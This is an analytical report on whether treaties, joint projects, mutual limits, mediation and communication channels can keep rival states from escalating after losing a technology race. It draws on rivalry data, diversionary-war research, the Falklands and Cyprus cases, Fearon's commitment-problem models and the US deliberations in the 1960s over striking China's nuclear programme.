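# Whether Shared International Arrangements Let Rival States Lose a Technology Race Without Escalation

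## What it means to lose a technology race

In a technology race, rival states each try to reach a technical goal first because they expect being first to matter. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put a person on the Moon, and many commentators now describe American and Chinese work on artificial intelligence as a race. A race usually leaves one state behind, and its government may try to recover its position through threats, sabotage or armed force. Such a move is escalation, as is a step from a lower level of force to a higher one.

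The question in this report is whether a shared arrangement between rivals can make losing tolerable enough that the loser does not escalate. The arrangement might be a treaty, a jointly run project, an agreed limit on both sides or an international body. Whether it works depends first on what the loser fears.

### Three kinds of loss

A military loss means the winner can now coerce the loser by threatening harm that the loser can neither prevent nor retaliate against. A loss of standing means other states see who came second and treat the loser accordingly. A domestic loss means people at home blame the government, and its leaders may lose power.

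These kinds of loss often occur together, but they don't have to. If state B builds a machine that reads state A's military codes, and only the two intelligence services know, then A has suffered a serious military loss but no other kind, and its government has a reason to keep quiet about it.

Suppose A and B race to land a crew on Mars, and B's crew lands first on live television. A has lost rank in the eyes of foreign governments, but its army is as safe as it was the day before, and its voters may never have cared much about Mars.

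A loss can be purely domestic. Suppose A's government promised its voters the world's first commercial fusion plant, but B builds one first and sells plants cheaply to everyone, including A. A gets cheap electricity, and nobody abroad thinks less of it because a dozen countries had tried and failed. But the opposition campaigns on the broken promise and wins the election.

A promise by B never to attack would help only in the first of the three cases. A remedy for one loss can also make another worse. If A publicly accepts a lower ceiling on its weapons than B in return for guarantees, A may well be safer, but every foreign ministry can see from the text that A came second.

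### Finish lines and prizes

Some technology races have a finish line. Once a state has set off the first atomic explosion or landed the first person on the Moon, the question of who came first is settled. Other races are open-ended. Missile accuracy and the speed of computer chips can always improve, and a state that trails this year may lead in five years. The loser of a race with a finish line loses standing in a single day, while a state trailing in an open-ended race loses it gradually and keeps some hope of catching up, which probably makes drastic action less tempting. But an open-ended race also has no natural point at which both sides could stop.

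The stakes of losing also depend on whether the winner can keep the technology to itself. A monopoly on a decisive weapon is valuable because the rival lacks it, whereas a vaccine or a reactor design can serve both countries at once. Suppose a technology is worth 10 to any state that has it. If the winner can shut the loser out and then extract concessions worth 5, the winner ends with 15 and the loser with minus 5, a gap of 20. If both can use the technology and the winner gains only a head start worth 2, the winner ends with 12 and the loser with 10, so the loser has little reason to fight over the result. Shared arrangements largely try to turn the first kind of contest into the second.

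Two countries can share the use of a technology more easily than the status of being first to develop it, which belongs to only one of them unless they develop it together.

### Strategic rivalry

The same race is more dangerous between some pairs of states than others. France and Germany compete in many industries today, but neither plans for an attack by the other. Political scientists reserve the term strategic rivalry for a lasting relation in which two states see each other as competitors, threats and enemies. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, 2008) examines 173 such pairs from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Competition or threat alone does not qualify a pair, so the book excludes France and Germany after 1955, because they competed without military threat. It also excludes Israel and Lebanon, because Israeli leaders feared attacks from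 Lebanese territory but did not worry much about the Lebanese army.

*Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008), a chapter of the same book, reports that strategic rivals opposed each other in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816 (77.3%), the figure that later writers repeat most. The share rises to 41 of 47 wars (87.2%) in the twentieth century and 21 of 23 (91.3%) after 1945.

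How the researchers picked the rivals matters a good deal, because an older method comes close to using past fighting to predict fighting. It counts military clashes and labels a pair "enduring rivals" once it has had enough of them within a set period. Poast (2020) points out in *Competitors, Adversaries, or Enemies?* that this method also misses pairs that armed against each other for decades but never fought. Thompson and his co-authors instead read diplomatic histories and news reports to find out when the key decision-makers on each side saw the other as both competitor and enemy.

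*Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025) sets out the tests behind the more recent list of rivals, which comes from *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics* (Thompson, Sakuwa and Hosur Suhas). Two states count as rivals only if their hostility is mutual, military conflict between them is possible, and each regards the other as "in the same league". Estonia may consider Russia an enemy, but the two are not rivals, because neither sees the other as a competitor. When a government's documents show that its members disagreed, the coders use the views of those who controlled foreign policy. The list includes China and the United States as ideological rivals from 1949 to 1972 and as rivals over influence and prestige since 1996.

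This method largely avoids the circularity, but a historian who knows that two countries later fought may more readily see enmity in their earlier letters. The share of wars attributed to rivals also depends on how rivalry is defined and how the counting is done. Dreyer, in *Perceptions of Rivalry*, cites the Colaresi book for "approximately two-thirds" of wars, and The Strategy Bridge's *Great Strategic Rivalries* gives "over half" since 1815 for the narrower class of enduring rivals. All of these shares are large for such a small group of states.

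Most wars involve rivals, but in the data that Garfinkel and colleagues use for 1950 to 2019, 61% of the pairs that were ever rivals never had an active armed conflict. Conflict is still far more common between rivals than between other states, occurring in 5.75% of the yearly records for rival pairs and 0.03% of those for other pairs.

Those same figures imply that rivals make up only about 45% of all the records with armed conflict, even though rivals were on opposite sides in 91.3% of wars since 1945. The percentages probably differ because of how they are counted. A war counts toward the 91.3% if at least one pair of rivals was on opposite sides, while the yearly records list every pair of opponents separately. Most of the non-rival pairs that fought were on opposite sides in Korea or Vietnam. So nearly every war after 1945 involved rivals, who drew in many countries that were not rivals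 of each other.

States have rarely conceded an entire rivalry peacefully. Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, reports that 76 of the rivalries since 1815 ended in de-escalation, with neither side giving up its capacity to compete. In 62 others one side did lose that capacity, 48 times through military defeat or political or economic collapse and 14 times by conceding without a fight. Those 14 concessions are about one in ten of the 138 endings. (His article from a month earlier, *Strategic Rivalries* (2026), gives 15 concessions, but only 14 fits the total.) The figure is at best a rough guide to technology races, because a state can lose a race and remain a serious competitor.

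Echevarria, who teaches at the US Army War College, holds that rivals share one overriding aim, to undermine each other's capacity to compete. If he is right, shared arrangements can do little, because the winner would want the loser to suffer and would see anything that softened the loss as a wasted advantage. But 55% of the rivalries he counts wound down with both competitors intact, which fits poorly with so strong a claim. He also grants, in the earlier article, that there is a risk of war if a rival loses too much capacity too quickly. This relates to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it fears being weaker later.

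### The German bomb that was not coming

Whether states are in a race, like whether they are rivals, depends on what their leaders believe at the time. A state can put its full effort into beating an opponent that has dropped out or never started. The best-known example is the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. The experiments that led to the discovery of nuclear fission took place in Germany in December 1938, and according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Allies had evidence of German interest in heavy water, which is useful in reactors. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this, but assumed that German physicists knew what American physicists knew and had started earlier.

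That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, his armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and labour elsewhere. Meanwhile, the Americans were moving from research to production, and by 1944 their project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product.

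Correcting the belief took more than two years. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was not leading to a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb seemed unlikely but that he could not yet rule one out. The British could offer him only an absence of evidence, and he thought the consequences of being wrong were too serious. In November 1944, after American investigators had gone through captured papers and laboratories in Europe, their scientific chief finally reported that Germany had no bomb and no early prospect of one.

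By late 1944, work on the bomb at Los Alamos no longer depended on the German threat. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat describes asking to leave the laboratory once he learned that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He lists, without much sympathy, his colleagues' reasons for staying: some wanted to see whether the calculations were right, some hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

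Ten German physicists were in British custody at Farm Hall, a country house, when they heard about Hiroshima. Until then, according to *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy 1995), they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. They had been behind for years but felt it only when the news came. A loss of standing can likewise begin when people learn the result.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article draws a warning from this case and from the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty for the United States. The article says the scientists of 1942 were right to press ahead, given what they knew. But their sprint also helped create a real competitor, because it gave Soviet spies something to steal. The article also cites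 the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so provoke others into chasing it. Whether China is racing for the same goal as the United States is disputed.

### Five kinds of shared arrangement

States have tried many ways to make such contests less dangerous. Most fall into five categories, and each category applies mainly to one or two of the three losses.

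| Arrangement | What the rivals do | Loss it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | Agree that no state may own a place or resource and all may use it under common rules | Military: the winner cannot shut the loser out | Who arrived first |
| Joint project | Build the thing together and share the credit | Standing and domestic: there is no second place to explain | Military use of what each partner learns |
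| Mutual limit | Cap or ban what both may build or deploy | Military: the gap cannot grow past a known point | Cheating, and the rank that the caps imply |
| Outside mediator or court | Let a third party propose terms or give a ruling | Domestic: leaders can say they accepted a fair settlement | Whether the loser can enforce the terms |
| Communication channel | Keep a direct line open for warnings and explanations | Military: fewer false alarms about an attack or a breakthrough | The race itself |

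A mutual limit needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to it. A mediator helps a losing government mainly by providing political cover, an outside justification that makes a concession less damaging at home.

The border conflict between Peru and Ecuador, one of the opening cases Colaresi and colleagues use, was over territory, not technology, but it gives some idea of how losing the prize differs from losing standing in practice. Outside mediation helped to keep crises in 1981 and 1991 from growing into war. In 1995 the two countries did fight, with between 500 and 1,500 deaths, and then negotiated a compromise over the prize in which Peru got the definitive boundary it wanted and Ecuador got access to the Amazon Basin. Colaresi and colleagues think it probably also helped that Ecuadorians felt they had fought well this time and avenged their defeat of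 1941. If so, the settlement was acceptable partly because Ecuador had recovered standing on the battlefield, which is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone hoping that a mediator can supply it instead.

If two states are at peace and one wrongly believes the other is racing it, a communication channel may correct the mistake. It would not have helped in 1942, because Germany and the United States were at war and the Americans could not have trusted a German denial. Groves hesitated to accept even the word of his British allies.

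## Why a threatened leader might choose conflict

Of the three kinds of loss, a domestic one is the least obvious cause of war. Fighting the winner won't change the result of the race, but it may help a leader whose voters or generals are angry about losing. Political scientists use the term "diversionary war" for a conflict that a leader starts or prolongs to improve his or her position at home, and they have argued for decades about how often such wars happen. If such wars are common, an arrangement between rivals has to protect the losing leader as well as the losing country.

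### How a conflict could help a leader

One reason is the rally effect. People who sense a foreign threat tend to feel more attached to their nation and to set aside their quarrels with its leader. The leader can also blame his own failures on the enemy. American polls suggest that the effect can be large but brief. Gallup put President Kennedy's approval at 61% just before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, 76% in December and 61% again by the following June.

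The political scientist John Mueller, who described the rally-round-the-flag effect in 1970, included dramatic technological developments among the events that produce it. His examples included Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union put into orbit in 1957, before the United States had launched one. Losing a race might therefore make the losing country's leader more popular without any fighting, provided the public sees the winner as a threat and doesn't hold the leader responsible for the loss.

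The other mechanism, gambling for resurrection, does not depend on a surge of patriotism. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, start from the difficulty citizens have controlling a leader who knows far more than they do about a foreign intervention. Controlling him is even harder when he expects to lose office anyway. If the war fails, the country loses lives and money, while he loses only an office he was about to lose. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, call his punishment truncated, because war cannot take away more days in office than he would have had at peace.

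The rally effect requires only a threat, so a leader could provoke a small crisis, gain support and then compromise. But a leader who gambles on conflict to stay in power has to win something, so he is much harder to satisfy with a chance to look tough.

### The arithmetic of the gamble

Suppose a leader whose country has lost a race will keep office with probability 0.2 if he accepts the result. Part of that danger may come from audience costs, the punishment at home for taking a public stand and then backing down. He could instead start a conflict with the winner, which has a 0.3 chance of success. After a success he keeps office with probability 0.9, and after a failure with probability 0.05. His chance of survival if he fights is then:

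0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

The threatened leader does better by starting the conflict, even though it will probably fail. He has a 0.2 chance of surviving a peaceful loss, and conflict improves on that if its chance of success is above about 0.18. A more secure leader, with a 0.5 chance of surviving a peaceful loss, would need a chance of success of at least 0.53 to take the same gamble.

A shared arrangement changes this leader's choice if it raises his chance of surviving a peaceful loss above 0.305. This threshold is low enough that a leader with a 0.35 chance has no reason to fight, even though he will probably still lose power. But the arrangement has to help the leader himself. A treaty might protect his country from coercion but leave his chance at 0.2, or reduce it further if the opposition can call the treaty a surrender.

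This calculation wrongly treats every loss of office as equally bad. Some leaders retire safely, while others go to prison or die. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) base their theory in *Leaders and International Conflict* on this difference. They argue that leaders who expect a regular removal, such as through an election, have little to gain and much to lose from international conflict. Leaders who expect a coup or a revolution have much to gain and little to lose.

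To see how much this matters, suppose that in the same example office is worth 10 to the leader, a quiet retirement 6 and prison 0, and the probabilities are unchanged.

| What awaits the leader if he falls | Value of accepting defeat | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement in every case | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Prison after a failed conflict, retirement otherwise | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Prison in every case | 2.0 | 3.05 |

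In the first row, conflict is still the better choice for the leader, but only slightly. In the second, he could leave office comfortably, but a failed conflict would take that away, so he accepts defeat even though fighting would give him a better chance of keeping office. In the third, he has no comfortable departure to lose, so he fights.

An arrangement could also work without improving a leader's chances of staying in power, by promising him a safe retirement only if he lost peacefully. The leader in the third row would stop wanting to fight once that retirement was worth about 1.3 on the same scale. But his successors would have to honour the promise, and they might have good reasons to put him on trial. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

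### What the statistics show

Historians were long more confident about diversion than statisticians. Levy (1989), in *Domestic Politics and War*, describes how historians of the First World War, following Fritz Fischer, came to stress the domestic sources of German policy. He contrasted such histories with statistical studies that had found no consistent link between trouble at home and conflict abroad in his critique of diversionary theory from the same year, which later researchers usually take as their starting point.

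Chiozza and Goemans partly blamed how researchers had set up the tests. Most had used one record for each country in each year, although the theory is about leaders. In 1953, for example, the United States had two presidents, and the newly elected Eisenhower, not the outgoing Truman, started a crisis with Guatemala. Causation also runs both ways, since a leader's weakness may affect the risk of conflict and conflict may affect his hold on office.

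Their 2003 study therefore used one record per leader per year. The data covered 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, and the analysis used 7,776 records for the 1,364 leaders with complete information. They first predicted each leader's risk of losing office and risk of starting a crisis from other variables, then used each prediction to help explain the other outcome.

Contrary to the theory, Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. They also found that a higher risk of a crisis made leaders more likely to lose office. They suggest that democracies start fewer crises overall because their leaders are less secure. Economic growth directly reduced the risk of a crisis, but it also raised that risk by making leaders safer in office.

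This makes sense if leaders choose their wars with some care. Chiozza and Goemans cite work by Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, who examined 191 cases of states taking part in wars between 1823 and 1974. They found that victory lengthened leaders' time in office and heavy battle deaths shortened it. A leader with broad support can survive a defeat, so he can take the risk, whereas a weak leader may lose office if a war fails. The leader in the worked example has a 0.2 chance of staying in office if he remains at peace. If that chance were 0.4, which is still insecure, he would choose peace.

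Mitchell and Prins (2004), in *Rivalry and diversionary uses of force*, used high inflation as their measure of domestic trouble. They found that inflation raised the probability that a state would start a militarised dispute with a strategic rival, but lowered the probability that it would start one with a state that was not a rival.

These findings may be compatible. The 2003 study looked at each leader separately and did not record whom he faced, a limitation it acknowledges when discussing the costs of its design. If trouble at home makes leaders more aggressive towards rivals and more cautious towards everyone else, a study that combines rivals and non-rivals could easily find caution on average, because most pairs of states are not rivals. Inflation also differs from the risk of losing office, since a dictator may preside over terrible inflation and be in no danger.

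Mitchell and Thyne's *Contentious issues as opportunities for diversionary behavior* narrows the finding further. Among states with competing claims against each other, high inflation made a militarised dispute more likely when the issue was highly salient and the two sides had already used or threatened force over it. Economic trouble therefore seems to make existing quarrels more dangerous, but it is less clear that it creates new ones.

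One weakness of these tests is that preparing for war can itself cause inflation, which would then look like a cause of the conflict. Tests based on natural disasters avoid this problem because war preparations don't cause disasters. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* that disasters disrupt otherwise stable rivalries and are more likely to lead to further conflict than to peace. But a disaster can also change each side's military capabilities, so these tests don't isolate leaders' motives either.

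### Which leaders have the most to fear

Chiozza and Goemans's 2011 book partly explains why insecurity appeared to make leaders peaceful in their earlier study. They separate the fear of forcible removal from the fear of regular removal, and test the difference on more than 80 years of international conflict and on the history of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918. The fear of forcible removal is what makes conflict attractive. A prime minister facing a bad election and a general facing a coup may be equally likely to be out of office next year, but the general is more likely to choose conflict.

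Dictatorships also differ in how readily they start conflicts. Brian Lai and Dan Slater compared authoritarian governments between 1950 and 1992 and found that military regimes started more disputes than single-party regimes. They argued that a ruling party helps a government manage the elite and the public, and that military rulers without one have more reason to use conflict abroad to win support at home. Jessica Weeks likewise found that military juntas and personal dictators were more belligerent than civilian regimes in which other elites could remove the leader.

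Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, examines coup risk more directly, using global data from 1962 to 2000. He expects autocrats to lose their incentive for diversion as military funding rises, presumably because well-funded officers have less reason to overthrow them. He expects democracies to keep diverting because more funding gives them more military capability. He reports strong support for the theory.

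This is hard to reconcile with the claim that elected leaders have little to gain from conflict. Mitchell and Prins offer a possible compromise. They argue that democratic leaders have the greatest incentive to divert but fewer chances to do it, because their governments are transparent enough for other states to see what they are doing. The evidence does not settle which account is right, and the answer matters for any arrangement between a democracy and a one-party state.

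### Why targets may keep out of the way

Transparency matters because a foreign government has a reason to avoid a fight if it can see that a rival leader would benefit from one. Political scientists call this strategic avoidance.

Suppose two states are bargaining over something worth 100. A war would on average give each of them half, but each would lose 10 in the fighting. State A should accept any deal that gives it more than 40, and state B should accept any deal that leaves it more than 40, so both prefer a settlement anywhere within a range of 20. Now suppose A's leader is in trouble at home and a fight would be worth 15 to him personally. He will refuse anything below 55, and the range shrinks to 5. State B can now expect to keep no more than 45, and runs a greater risk of war if the bargaining goes wrong. It does better to wait until A's leader is secure or out of office before opening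 the dispute.

Rival states may avoid challenging a leader who is at risk of losing office, because that leader may have more reason to fight. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, found that other states became less likely to target leaders as the leaders' risk of losing office rose. Leeds and Davis had already found something similar among 18 democracies between 1952 and 1988, and concluded that vulnerability at home appeared to strengthen deterrence. Fordham (2005), in *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force*, found qualified support for the idea in records of daily events between the United States and its rivals.

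If states are most careful not to provoke the leaders who most want a fight, the statistics will understate how tempted weak leaders are to start a conflict to distract from problems at home. The records will show weak governments with peaceful borders, and a researcher might conclude that their leaders did not want a conflict when in fact they lacked a good pretext.

But avoidance cannot rescue the theory completely. It explains well why other states leave a troubled leader alone, and less well why he does not start something himself. The 2004 study also found no sign of a rally effect: the risk of becoming a target had no discernible effect on a leader's risk of losing office. If there is no rally, it is unclear what the foreign governments were avoiding. Cross-national polling now suggests that militarised disputes on average reduce support for leaders, so the famous American examples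 may be exceptions. (Leaders can still believe in the effect, of course, and act on it.)

Avoidance also resembles a shared arrangement in that a winner who knows the losing leader is in trouble can choose not to press its advantage or humiliate him. Doing this quietly helps because the losing leader does not need to sign anything. Avoidance fails if the winner can't tell how much trouble he is in, which is more likely with a closed government.

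### Argentina in 1982 and Turkey in 1974

Because the statistics may miss diversion, it helps to examine why particular wars happened. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, studied Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, two cases the theory should easily explain. He found little support for it in either, which gives less reason to expect diversion elsewhere.

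The Falklands War is the standard example of a diversionary war. Argentina's military government was unpopular, and its troops landed on the islands three days after a large demonstration against it on 30 March 1982. *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (Oakes 2006) makes the fullest case for diversion. It argues that governments facing unrest choose among several responses, and that Argentina's was too weak to placate its opponents with reforms or to repress them, which left conflict abroad as the remaining option.

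Documents that Argentina declassified in 2012 make it harder to believe that the junta invaded the Falklands to distract from trouble at home. They come from a postwar government commission and include testimony from all three members of the junta. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses them to reconstruct the decision. The junta formally decided on 5 January 1982, at least two months before the situation at home deteriorated, and naval commanders dated the real decision to late December. The invasion came early, on 2 April instead of 15 May, because of an unplanned confrontation with Britain on South Georgia.

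The junta also did not prepare to exploit a rally. The economy minister learned of the invasion on the morning it happened, and the intelligence secretary, who would have run any propaganda campaign, heard on the night of the landing. The military had been just as aggressive when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup and with the economy recovering, the junta sent a fleet to take disputed islands from Chile. A storm stopped the fleet, and the Pope then mediated.

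The evidence also counts against gambling for resurrection, at least in its simple form, which requires leaders to believe they have some chance of winning. Admiral Anaya, a member of the junta, testified that "we could never win a war against Great Britain", and the officers expected a British military response. They then turned down at least four proposals that would have left Argentina better off than defeat, including mediation by the United States, Peru and the United Nations secretary-general.

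This testimony calls for caution because the officers were speaking to a commission whose job was to assign responsibility for a lost war. Saying that they had acted for national territory was surely more comfortable than saying that they had acted to save their own positions. Although they spoke in secret and under oath, and investigators compared their accounts, the planning documents from January are better evidence because they predate the defeat. The lack of a propaganda campaign could also reflect a wish for secrecy.

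Schenoni and colleagues also mention that, according to recent historical work, General Galtieri agreed to the invasion in exchange for the navy's support when he became president in December 1981. I think this is evidence for the opposite view because, if true, it means a leader did accept a war to secure his office. He had to satisfy admirals rather than the public, so the case fits the argument about forcible removal better than it fits the rally effect.

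Turkey's case is different because its government had a foreign reason to act, whatever its position at home. It landed troops on Cyprus in July 1974, days after a coup there that the military government in Athens had backed. The Turkish government was also elected, and its leader could expect to survive losing office. If Chiozza and Goemans are right about which leaders gamble, Cyprus was never the easy case that Fravel took it to be, and its failure to fit is weak evidence about governments that fear a coup.

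Fravel's two cases still seriously weaken the claim that unrest commonly leads to war. Unrest can even make a government more accommodating, as when China compromised over its borders during periods of domestic unrest. Force abroad also may not be a very good remedy. According to a review by the political scientist Karl DeRouen, Oakes's later book, *Diversionary War*, concludes that economic policy does more to calm domestic unrest.

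### From unrest to a lost race

None of these tests measures what happens when a leader's trouble comes from losing a technology race. They used inflation, disasters and the general risk of losing office, so applying their results to a race assumes that losing it would threaten a leader in much the same way. That is doubtful for inflation, which hurts most households every week, while few people suffer directly when a foreign laboratory makes a breakthrough first. A government that never promised victory may also face no political penalty for coming second.

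Schenoni and colleagues prefer to explain the Falklands war as the junta's reaction to a long national decline, and this explanation may apply better to a technology race. Argentina fell from the world's 8th largest economy in 1960 to its 22nd in 1980, and its officers saw the islands as part of what the country had lost. The explanation draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, adjust slowly to losses, and take bigger risks to recover them than they would for an equal gain. A small group of officers made the decision without advice from the civilian ministries, so there was nobody to dissuade them.

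A state that led a technology for decades and then lost the lead could fit that description. But the explanation also depends on a tangible loss, such as territory, that leaders can imagine taking back. A lost race leaves nothing similar to take back, though the nearest equivalents might be a chip factory, a key supplier or a disputed island that matters for the technology. On this account, guaranteeing the leader's political survival would do little good, because he would be trying to recover his country's position rather than his own.

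The technology itself affects a losing leader's odds in a conflict. Suppose the winner's lead gives it better weapons, and the chance of a successful conflict falls from 0.3 to 0.1. In the first version of the example, fighting now gives the leader a 0.135 chance of survival, which is worse than the 0.2 he gets by accepting defeat. So a leader who has already lost badly may be less dangerous than one who is about to. A leader is most tempted to fight while the race is still close enough for a conflict to succeed, and if he sees that period ending, he has a reason to act before it does.

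## Why falling behind can lead to attack or reckless haste

A government can have a reason to fight over a lost race even if it is in no danger of losing office. If it expects the winner to be much stronger in a few years, it may prefer a war now to the terms it would have to accept later. A trailing government may also try to catch up by rushing and taking less care, which puts other countries at risk if the technology is dangerous.

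### A bargain that would not last

Because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that a commitment problem keeps a rising power from giving a declining one enough to prevent an attack.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 next year, because its rival is about to win a technology race. A war costs each side 0.2 once, and its winner takes the prize in both years. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect:

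0.7 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2

If the declining state stays at peace, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the declining state could get only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 by fighting, so the rising state will leave it no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks.

The war leaves the rising state with only 0.4, so it would promise its rival more than 0.1 next year to avoid fighting. A guarantee of 0.2 would make the declining state indifferent between peace and war, and anything between 0.2 and 0.6 would leave both sides better off than fighting. But once next year comes, the rising state has no reason to give more than 0.1, and the declining state can foresee this.

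| What happens | Declining state | Rising state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Peace, with no guarantee for next year | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Peace, and the rising state keeps a promise to pay 0.3 next year | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Peace, and a limit on the rising state leaves its rival a 0.45 chance of winning next year | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

The last row doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise to pay. With a 0.45 chance of winning, the declining state could get 0.25 next year by fighting, so its rival has to offer it that much. Any limit that keeps the declining state's chance above 0.4 prevents the war. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to restrict its new strength, or transfer some of it, to avoid an attack. He sees the same logic in the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others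 make matching gains.

Both sides in this example know the odds and each other's motives, and neither is unusually aggressive. The peace that the declining state would have to accept next year is bad enough to give it a reason to attack now, even if it doesn't fear being attacked.

An arrangement meant to prevent this kind of war therefore has to limit the winner's strength in a way the winner can't quickly undo. Such a limit changes the 0.1 that the losing country will get next year. Sharing the credit or softening the announcement may help the losing leader survive at home, but it doesn't change that share.

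The concessions themselves can also shift power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and war followed. Robert Powell (2006) argues that such disputes share the same basic mechanism with preventive wars and with attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first. A state that gives up advanced chips or research staff in a settlement could likewise help its rival press for more.

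The problem gets worse over a horizon longer than two years. Suppose the prize returns every year and each state values next year's prize at 90% of this year's, so that holding it permanently is worth 10. Take a state that is already weaker, with a 0.3 chance of winning now and 0.05 next year. War now is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 = 2.8. Peace is worth at most 1 this year plus 0.27 for all later years. The state attacks because even the whole of this year's prize would not make up for the permanent loss. In the two-year version, its rival could have kept the peace by offering it enough in the first year.

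### Why such wars are rarer than the model implies

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, who quotes him, is more cautious about the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But at the start of the crisis, those leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war but did not amount to a decision to start one.

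The model also assumes states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate the future balance from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this version, but fewer than in the older models. This probably matters a good deal in a technology race, where governments often can't tell what a breakthrough will be worth until someone has made it.

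Uncertainty about the rising state's aims can also help prevent war. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that practises limited containment learns enough from its rival's behaviour to avoid war, even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational in the model only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. Strategic rivals already see each other as enemies, so they come closer to that condition than most states do.

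*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investments that governments choose to make. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack, which gives the government a reason not to invest. If the rival can't see it, the government may try to finish in secret and reveal the new balance of power only once it is in place. Because the rival knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is investing.

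The worked example shows how good detection has to be. Suppose the stronger state's chance of winning will stay at 0.7 unless the weaker one secretly builds a new weapon, which would cut it to 0.3. War is worth 1.2 to the stronger state, so a peaceful division must give it at least that much and can leave the weaker state 0.8. If the secret programme succeeds, the weaker state gives up 0.1 next year instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If the stronger state discovers the programme in time, war follows and leaves the weaker state with 0.4 instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.4. The gain and loss are equal, so an even chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation. If discovery is less likely than that, the stronger state has good reason to suspect even a rival that is building nothing.

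Such suspicion can contribute to war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq was hiding weapons programmes, but inspectors afterwards found no active nuclear weapons programme.

### China's bomb and the strikes on weaker states

American officials seriously considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, then decided against it. One adviser remembered that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous aeroplane could destroy the Chinese facilities.

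McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed such discussions as mere talk. But Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials began contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan, and that Bundy himself sought Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary on 21 June 1963 about a White House meeting on the test ban talks. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the official published record leaves out a passage in his entry about an "accidental drop" on those facilities.

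The case for an attack weakened as officials studied it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had shown no interest in joint action, and acting without Moscow would have been very damaging politically. Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded in late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not pose a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) suggests that a State Department study from April 1964 may have been influential. According to the study, a strike could miss important facilities, and China would continue to build the bomb.

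Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, disagreed and expected a nuclear China to remain cautious. In October 1964 an office in the Defense Department warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. But President Johnson was campaigning for election at the time and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

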